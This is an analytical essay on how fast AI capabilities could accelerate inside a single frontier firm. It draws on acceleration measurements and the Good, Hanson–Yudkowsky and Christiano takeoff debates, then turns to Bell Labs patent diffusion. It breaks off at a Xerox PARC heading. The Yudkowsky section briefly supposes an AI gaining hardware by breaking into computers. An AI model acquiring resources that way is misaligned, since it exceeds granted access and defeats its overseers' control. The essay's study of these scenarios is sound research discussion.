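# How fast could machine intelligence advance inside a single large firm?

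## What the question asks, and how fast AI advances now

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now use those models to help build the next ones by having them write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs. Researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about how much this could speed up AI progress. Some think a single large firm, using only its own staff, computing power and research practices, could make AI advance many times faster than it has so far. Others expect a moderate gain that soon runs into limits.

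*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that such an explosion would follow. Good could reason only about a hypothetical machine, but in 2026 there are real firms to measure. Those measurements need to specify what is speeding up and what it is being compared with.

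### How a company makes a better model

A language model starts as a very large program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the company runs it through an enormous body of text and code and adjusts it to improve its predictions. In post-training, the company fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, for instance on mathematics problems whose results a program can check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks these later techniques mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026).

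Much of the research happens before the big training run. A researcher proposes a change, such as a cleaner mix of data or a new arrangement of the network's layers, and the team compares small models trained with and without it. Changes that help are then tested on larger models, because many ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one. An essay on software progress in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on this problem. Other ideas work only on larger models. Training a model to reason, for example, works very well on larger models but would probably have been a waste of effort on one as small as GPT-2. The team then combines the changes that survived and commits to one large run. Davidson and colleagues put the time for training a new leading model at about three months, though post-training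 improvements take much less. Researchers have to wait for the computers to finish this work, however quickly they think.

So the inputs are people, data, computing power and now the labour of AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) lists the same inputs, the newest being "coding agents" (AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves). The firm uses computing power both to try out ideas (experiment compute) and to train the final model (training compute). Both need the same chips, so using more for one leaves fewer for the other.

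### Effective compute

A model can be better than its predecessor because the firm spent more computation on it, or because the firm had better methods. Effective compute puts both on one scale. Suppose a firm trains a model with 100 units of computation, and a year later its researchers can reach the same ability with 25. That is an efficiency gain of 4. If the firm now spends the full 100 units with the new methods, it gets the model that the old methods would have produced from 400. Hence:

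effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Software progress is growth in the efficiency gain while computing power stays fixed. "Software" here includes data as well as algorithms. A compute multiplier is a single innovation that cuts the computation needed for a given ability.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so if training compute grows 3.5-fold in a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has recently produced one jump as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At tenfold growth a year, each such jump takes about three years.

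### Three claims about acceleration, and one firm against the industry

The word "acceleration" covers several claims, and people slide between them.

Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now produce with it. Raw counts of output overstate it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of their job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, put that figure into several standard economic models, and all of them gave an uplift of more than 2. He assumed that a line of code is as good as it used to be, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

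Faster research is different from faster growth in capabilities, meaning what the models can do. Researchers who work twice as fast do not get better models twice as fast if they spend the time saved waiting for experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes the company's researchers writing code faster and running more experiments, but adds that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as these measures. Capabilities can also grow faster without any help from AI, because a firm buys more chips or somebody finds a better way to train models.

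The strongest claim is that acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. According to Davidson and colleagues, this requires that doubling research input more than doubles the output. If that condition fails, automating research still speeds up progress at first, but progress may then slow again. A firm could run at twice its old pace for years without meeting the condition.

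All of this can be true of one firm but not of the industry, or the other way round. The industry's frontier is the best score that anyone has reached by a given date, so different firms can hold the record at different times. In Epoch AI's data on the capability frontier, which run to August 2026, OpenAI holds ten of the thirteen records since September 2024, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. A single firm's scores can rise faster than the industry's record simply because the firm is catching up. Between Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), Anthropic's best public score on Epoch's scale rose by 12.5 points while the overall record rose by 9.4. This difference is weak evidence because it rests on only two models, each with an error margin of about three points, but it shows why a firm's acceleration and the industry's need separate measurements.

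Firms also hold back models that they use internally. Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that AI progress took one step up and otherwise continued at the same rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that someone who looked only at the company's public models could still make that argument.

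### A yardstick for speed

A convenient way to measure a firm's speed is to count how many years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, it makes in one calendar year. An acceleration factor of 2 means the firm makes two years' worth in one. METR used this measure when it concluded from Anthropic's benchmark scores that the firm had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

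*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports the finding. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026).

An acceleration factor is almost meaningless without a baseline period. Suppose the frontier once rose by 6 points a year on some index and now rises by 14. The industry is already advancing at 2.3 times the old rate. A firm that raised its own rate to 28 points a year would make as much progress in one year as the industry makes in two years at the current rate, or in nearly five at the old one.

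The unit has one advantage over effective compute. Estimates of software progress differ enormously, as the figures below show, but nobody disputes when GPT-3 and GPT-4 appeared. A higher estimate of software progress mostly implies that each past jump took more effective compute than people had thought, and it doesn't change how quickly those jumps came.

### Present rates

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) into one score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.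 The usual error margin on a model's score equals two or three months of progress at 14 points a year.

METR uses a more concrete measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, compares METR's original estimate, a doubling every 7 months, with the trend in its updated data for models from 2024 and 2025, a doubling about every 3.5 months. The time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second. Progress here is most naturally measured in doublings, so this counts as a twofold speedup.

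The faster figure is open to doubt. One reader replied to the post that the horizon at 80% reliability barely moved after GPT-4, rose quickly as firms scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope. The two horizons used to move together, and it is unclear why they would diverge. METR's tasks also mostly involve coding, where the companies concentrate their efforts.

Training compute has historically grown 3- to 4-fold a year, according to Whitfill and colleagues, cited in the same post. The world's stock of AI chips ultimately limits training compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

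Software progress is the least certain of these rates. Epoch AI's essay collects the main estimates, by Ho and colleagues in 2024 and 2025, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by Scher. Each estimate is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given ability falls in a year.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
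| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× (median); 20× (overall guess) | 2× to 200×, for the overall guess |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of method. Ho and colleagues got 6× in 2025 from their main approach, and 10× and 20× from two alternatives. One common technique picks a level of ability, finds models that reach it with less and less computation, and fits a line through them. With so few models, the estimated rate can be far off. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

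The other technique fits a statistical model to many releases at once, and its weakness is its assumptions. In one of his own papers, the Epoch essayist had assumed that every company has equally good software at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill argued that, with this corrected, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Firms also publish little about the compute they spend on post-training, so all the estimates miss part of what has improved most since 2024.

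A deeper problem is that some of the measured software progress may come from growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper the essay discusses, compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Firms could get this increase by building bigger models, without any new discoveries. The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10^18 operations, and better data probably explains much of the progress too. But if the effect is real, a firm that multiplied its researchers without enlarging its training runs would gain less than past progress would lead us to expect.

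The essay estimates about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and notes that this might change from one day to the next. That much uncertainty seems fair, given how little anyone outside the companies knows.

### Has progress already accelerated?

An upward bend in a chart is weak evidence of acceleration, because an analyst can fit almost any curve to a dozen points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more rigorously, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

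They fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early models only and checked how well it predicted the later ones, with the following six months as the main test. Then they added one more observation to the early set and repeated the process. Curves that fit past data but predict poorly do badly on this test. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, and their broad conclusions held in all four.

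Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

Several of the steadily steepening curves also fit individual measures well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. Progress may have stepped up once to a new constant rate, or it may still be accelerating. The difference matters for the question of feedback inside a firm, because a single step needs only one cause. Epoch's researchers name some possible causes from the same few months, none of which involves AI doing AI research: heavier reinforcement learning, more computation spent while answering, and the written-out reasoning itself.

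WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its results best. Companies may not have trained their models to work within its tight limits on attempts and tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

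### Readings since April 2026

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and firms could no longer scale it up cheaply. The ECI shows no sign of a slowdown so far. The frontier kept rising in a straight line through the summer, and on November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's 137 would reach about 167 in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is about half a year ahead of that trend. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but that this is one data point.

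A single score also leaves out a lot. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split the index by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra had the record score in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

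OpenAI has published a different measure, the error its models make when they predict text they have not seen. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ECI rose by 27 points over the same period, so nearly all of that gain must have come from post-training and reasoning. Since GPT-5.3 the error has been falling again, and steeply. The measure covers only pretraining, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test data, so the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

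## Arguments that one project could race ahead, and arguments that it could not

People argued about whether AI could speed up its own development long before there was anything to measure. Most positions researchers hold today go back to a few texts, the oldest of which states the whole case in three sentences.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine able to outdo people at everything could also design better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

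Good's argument is hard to fault up to the point where a machine designs a better one, but an explosion does not necessarily follow, because successive improvements need not speed up. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better at designing machines, the successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The machines never get more than about 21% better than the first one. Or suppose every generation improves by a full 10% but takes twice as long as the one before. If the first redesign takes a year, the first five take 31 years and add up to a gain of 61%. An explosion requires each machine's extra ability to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next redesign, which Good assumed would happen.

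Good also started from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, whereas a company whose AI writes code well but judges experiments badly still needs people to do part of the work. His argument leaves open whether one company or many would own such machines.

### A firm that improves its own tools

Ownership of the gains was central to a debate in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that very rapidly makes itself more capable. Hanson accepted that growth could be fast, and his own extrapolation from economic history allowed for a world economy that doubles about once a month, but he doubted that a single project could keep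 the gains to itself.

Hanson opened with an imaginary start-up, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them in a loop, in which better tools make its toolmakers more productive and the toolmakers then build still better tools. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people improve other tools, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

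An AI company that uses its models to build better models follows much the same plan, though it has to sell its main product along the way to pay for computers.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and a forerunner of the web. The project seemed well placed to become an UberTool, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, a post from the debate, Hanson observed that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands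 of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not help with the most important part of the work. A word processor makes it easier to type and revise, but the hard part of writing happens in the writer's head. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour goes into typing and revising, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a group creates 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

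Despite their tone, the two men agreed that a firm can't pull away while most of its progress comes from elsewhere. Engelbart's small, underfunded group is a poor stand-in for a present-day AI company, which does a great deal of its own research. But such a company still buys its chips and reads other people's papers, so raising its own productivity speeds up only part of the progress it relies on. If it produced half of that progress, a 50% rise in its productivity would speed up the total by 25%.

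### Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local gain

Yudkowsky thought an AI that could do AI research would escape this limit, because its research could improve the system doing the research. Natural selection built brains, and brains built science and technology. Science made people far better at solving problems but left the brain itself unchanged. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories, by contrast, could install it in itself and use the improved memory on the next problem.

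Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to reinvesting interest. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, it has paid a total of $10, $20 and $30 after one, two and three years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows exponentially. Feedback replaces y = f(t), where a quantity depends only on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where its growth rate depends on its current size. In the bond example, the straight line y = m·t becomes the exponential y = e^(m·t), which solves dy/dt = m·y. Yudkowsky used this to explain why he would not extend past trends into a future with a feedback loop that the past lacked, though he didn't think anyone could predict a real AI by solving such an equation.

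Self-improvement can also stall. A compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) can optimise its own code, get a single 50% boost in speed and never improve again. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote, revised some of its own rules of thumb, used the new rules to revise a few more, and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out or grows depending on how many further neutrons each neutron releases. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and each releases an average of 0.9994 new ones, two or three are left after 10,000 rounds, whereas an average of 1.0006 produces about 400,000.

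He therefore expected an AI either to stall or to shoot upwards over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely. Extra hardware might tip a slowly improving AI into rapid growth. The brains of our ancestors grew about fivefold in roughly five million years, whereas an AI that rented computers or broke into them might have 5,000 times as much hardware within minutes. A few deep insights might have the same effect, just as calculus made many physics problems easy. During the debate he guessed that about ten such insights separated the AI of the time from a runaway one. He expected the gains to stay with the AI that made them because improvements to its code would not fit an AI with a different design.

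The comparison with a reactor exaggerates the divide between progress that dies out and progress that runs away. Yudkowsky's argument requires the multiplication factor, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, to stay above 1 as the AI improves. In research, the factor may fall as the easy improvements run out. Progress that starts with a factor above 1 would then slow gradually, without the factor having to be finely tuned. The factor also covers only work inside the self-improvement loop, which leaves out the time spent waiting for training runs.

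### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson thought intelligence was mostly a large stock of knowledge and separately developed parts. In a 2010 post that also appears in the collection, he compared a mind to New York. Nobody fully understands why the city works so well, and nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that suddenly outclasses all the others. Cities work because people have got a great many details right, and he thought minds also improve best a little at a time.

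Lenat had drawn a similar lesson from Eurisko, that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He went on to found Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found this plausible and admired the result, but Yudkowsky thought the project hopeless and said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon.

Hanson also argued that the winner of a technological contest gets further ahead when success depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones, and when the contestants' resources differ greatly. Leads shrink when information leaks, rivals share standards, or firms depend on one another's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He attributed the smaller inequality mainly to information leaking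 more easily, which he expected to continue.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how easily AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could do so, and he thought it would be hard even for two AIs of the same design, since each would form its own concepts. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a confusing variety of forms, as cars did when some ran on steam and others on petrol, and then settle on a standard one. He expected sharing to get easier as AI designs converged.

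A disagreement about evidence underlay these arguments. Hanson relied on ideas that economists had tested on earlier cases of innovation and growth, and he distrusted theories invented for one future event. Yudkowsky thought that putting self-improving AI in the same category as farming assumed the answer. Hanson's best reply was that Yudkowsky's theory did not fit history. As he read it, the theory implied that writing and scientific thinking had caused the biggest accelerations since language, because they changed how people think. But few early farmers could write, and what people did write had little to do with growing food. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that farming might have mattered because it fed more thinkers.

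### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky tried to specify the missing step in Good's argument in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He looked for limits on this return in the evolution of the brain.

*New report*, the post in which Yudkowsky announced the work, gives one example. The brains of early humans and their relatives kept growing as they evolved. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would have favoured more of it only if the benefit outweighed the extra energy needed. Yudkowsky inferred that each addition had become more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. He had already pointed out in 2008 that the human brain is only about three times the size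 expected for a primate of our build. He argued that if returns had been falling steeply, getting from a chimpanzee's abilities to a human's would have taken a far larger brain or far more time. The argument is ingenious, but it concerns evolution, which searches through genes without foresight, and the evidence stops at the human level. Researchers trying to improve how a language model is trained may face quite different returns.

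The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the issue into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from the project's staff, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the effort each further unit of improvement takes.

Suppose a firm's AI has a capability of 100. The staff supply 10 units of effort a year, and each unit raises capability by one point, so without help from the AI the firm gains 10 points a year. If the AI also supplies effort equal to a tenth of its capability, it adds 10 units in the first year, and the firm gains 20 points, an acceleration factor of 2. Whether progress speeds up or slows down after that depends on recalcitrance, the amount of effort each further point requires.

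| Effort needed per point | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20 | 22 | 24.2 |
| Rises in proportion to capability | 20 | 18.3 | 17.2 |
| Falls in proportion as capability rises | 20 | 26.4 | 36.1 |

When the effort per point rises, the firm's annual gain falls back towards 10 points, its pace before AI helped, even though the AI ends up doing nearly all the work. When the effort per point falls, the annual gain keeps accelerating. In that case, if the improvements feed back continuously instead of once a year, the formula gives infinite capability in just under seven years, so it must stop applying before then.

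Bostrom's formula is close to a definition and doesn't establish which row describes the real world. The answer also depends on how progress is measured. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since late 2024 while firms have used increasing amounts of computing power, so recalcitrance measured in index points has gone up. But time horizons have grown exponentially, so recalcitrance measured in hours of human work may well have gone down.

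### Slightly weaker AI comes first

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, arguing that even a very powerful AI would not arrive without warning. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in an online chat, later published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

Christiano argues that the AI that comes just before an incredibly intelligent one will probably be only slightly worse, so it should already transform the world and make the economy grow almost as fast. Growth would pass through something like 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%. Christiano's testable prediction is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

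He called this takeoff "slow" only because the change would arrive less abruptly. Weaker systems would already have changed a great deal by the time anyone built the incredibly intelligent AI. Doubling in four years still means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as an economy growing at 3%.

Gradual automation of research makes it less likely that one company will suddenly pull far ahead. Before a company has an AI that can do all of its research, it has one that can do most of it, and that AI already speeds up the work. Rivals a few months behind would have slightly weaker AI speeding up their research too. The leader would have to outpace rivals that were also accelerating, though its lead could still grow if a small advantage in AI produced a large advantage in research.

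Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have much effect. An almost critical pile existed an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, but piles like it produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added few new ideas to existing AI methods but still exceeded the trend in playing strength. This example is weaker than the others because DeepMind also spent far more on Go than earlier programmers had.

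He also expected obstacles outside the technology to hide gradual progress. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when the remaining delay is bureaucratic. He thought world output would stay on its usual trend until an AI became powerful enough to get around such obstacles, then depart from it abruptly. This objection is stronger against Christiano's test than against Christiano's argument as it applies inside a company, because a laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to use a better training method.

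Christiano and Yudkowsky's most useful disagreement was over whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans suggests that AI could also improve suddenly. Christiano's essay pointed out that evolution did not select for the ability to build reactors. A trait can improve suddenly when it isn't being selected for, but engineers work on usefulness directly and tend to improve it in steps. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He argued that a fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans a huge range of new abilities at once, so there must be designs in which a small change has that effect, and AI researchers might find one. He may be right that such designs exist, but the human case doesn't show that researchers will find one all at once, or that only one company will find it.

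### How the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. The leading AI systems make no use of its hand-coded facts and learn from enormous collections of text instead.

Hanson predicted the role of computing power much better than Yudkowsky did. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program, started the current boom by running a much older type of neural network on graphics chips. For most of the following decade, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. Anyone who relied on that guess would have badly misjudged the years that followed, though someone may yet find an algorithm that efficient.

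Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson clearly won the argument over general methods versus separate parts. The transformer now handles text, images, speech and code, and companies don't have to build a new system for every skill, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Yet the models learn from much of what people have written, so accumulated human knowledge matters a great deal, as Hanson said it would. Yudkowsky saw support for his side in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that mastered Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied that narrow tools had always been able to do this. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a much messier game, did start from records of human play.

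AI development has looked more like Hanson's picture, with large teams making many small changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4's advantage over its predecessor as the sum of a great many little improvements. Designs have also converged, so an improvement to the transformer can help any company that learns of it, although how fast such gains spread would have to be measured.

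Some of Hanson's later observations are out of date. In *Foom Update*, he wrote that the best systems of the day were not much better than the second and third best, and that they did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". Companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so "basically zero" is no longer accurate, even if people still direct the research.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for stating in December 2008 what would count against his view. In one scenario, programmers with only partial insight push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. The system already uses huge amounts of hardware and can't redesign itself. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. This scenario fairly describes much of what has happened since GPT-3. He ruled out the next stage, in which such an AI passes the smartest humans and keeps improving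 smoothly, with no explosion. The best models' failures on Epoch AI's own work suggest that this stage is still untested.

The record since 2021 also fits Christiano's account better than it fits a sudden leap by one project. Capabilities have risen quickly without one company getting far ahead of the others, and imperfect systems already help with research. But Yudkowsky had allowed for a period of smooth progress before the threshold, so smooth progress so far is weak evidence against him. Christiano's economic test is still undecided because world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one.

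## What large corporate laboratories have achieved

Engelbart's team, Hanson's example of people improving their own tools, was small and lost its funding. Much richer firms have run research laboratories since the early twentieth century, some with more money and staff than any competitor. Their history gives a rough idea of how much faster a field moves when one firm invests heavily in it.

### Bell Labs and the transistor

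Bell Labs was the research arm of the Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T). In the 1950s AT&T controlled 98% of the long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of the local ones. As a regulated monopoly, it could charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted return. Research counted as a cost, so telephone customers paid for it whether or not it led to a product.

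Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). A third were professional scientists and engineers, about 1% of all those in the country, and four were future Nobel laureates in physics. But most of the work was development. In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, Nelson (1962) counted about 11,000 employees, of whom only about 500 were research scientists and engineers. The other professionals designed particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military.

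The transistor, a small device that switches and amplifies electric current, came out of a research programme that Bell Labs started in 1946. The programme's physicists built on decades of work, much of it done elsewhere. A quantum theory of semiconductors (materials such as silicon that conduct electricity, but less well than metals) had existed since 1931, and before the war many scientists were already thinking about how to make an amplifier from a semiconductor. Current in a semiconductor travels both as negative electrons and as positive "holes", and a transistor depends on both, but researchers had paid attention only to whichever was more numerous in a given crystal.

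Bell Labs had a working transistor by December 1947, less than two years after the programme began. Building an industry around it took much longer. The more practical junction transistor followed in 1951 and the first silicon transistor in 1954. Other companies, including General Electric in 1951 and Fairchild in 1959, supplied some of the main manufacturing methods. When Nelson wrote his study, vacuum tubes, the older technology, still brought in about twice as much money as transistors.

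Bell Labs may have brought the first transistor forward by only a few months, since two German physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a very similar device in 1948. Bell's advantage probably mattered more in improving the transistor, because few other laboratories could have put so many physicists, chemists and metallurgists to work on it.

Bell also taught other companies how to make transistors. In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course, and over 30 companies then bought a licence for $25,000, an advance on royalties. AT&T shared the technology partly because the government was suing it, and its managers didn't want to draw attention to its market power. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from what others did with the device. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953, and its pocket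 radio of 1957 sold more than 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, got his start with transistors on Bell's course.

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, measured the effect through patent citations, since a patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They matched 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical class that had been cited equally often before 1952. After the course, other companies' citations of the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. Citations did not rise further when the royalties fell to zero in 1956, so access and instruction probably mattered more than price.

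The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because no other patent of the time was much like the transistor. Watzinger and colleagues had earlier used a broader set of patents and estimated a 52% rise. Nagler and colleagues also can't tell whether, without the licences, the later inventions would never have appeared or would only have appeared later, though even a delay matters for the question of speed.

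### The 1956 decree

The government's lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. This requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the United States.

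Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to study what happens when a dominant laboratory loses control of its inventions. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 others, matched by year, technical class and earlier citations. From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received new citations at about the same rate. The Bell patents began to receive more in 1955, when companies could already anticipate the settlement, and the gap closed around 1960 as the patents expired.

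Over those years other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they otherwise would have, or about 1,000 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the rise. Their citations went up by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, established companies.

Several well-known researchers left Bell Labs around this time, including William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, so the increase might have come from departing staff who took their knowledge with them. The economists checked this by separating out inventors who had worked at Bell or alongside former Bell employees. Citations from that group fell, and the whole increase came from people with no connection to Bell. Former insiders apparently already had better access to the technology.

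The decree had no measurable effect in telecommunications itself. Bell's operating companies went on buying their equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside the industry that Bell controlled. Another antitrust case broke up the Bell System in 1984. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors then rose by 19%, which they attribute to companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successor companies took out fewer patents but produced as many top inventions as before.

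A firm that keeps its discoveries to itself can therefore lead its field while the field as a whole moves more slowly. Citations count later inventions but don't measure how much those inventions improved anything, so the 17% is not a rate of progress. Bell's patents were already public, and the decree only gave people permission to use them. AI companies rely more on secrecy, so their rivals may not know there is anything to copy. But an employee who changes jobs can take a secret along much more easily than the right to use a patent.

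### Xerox PARC

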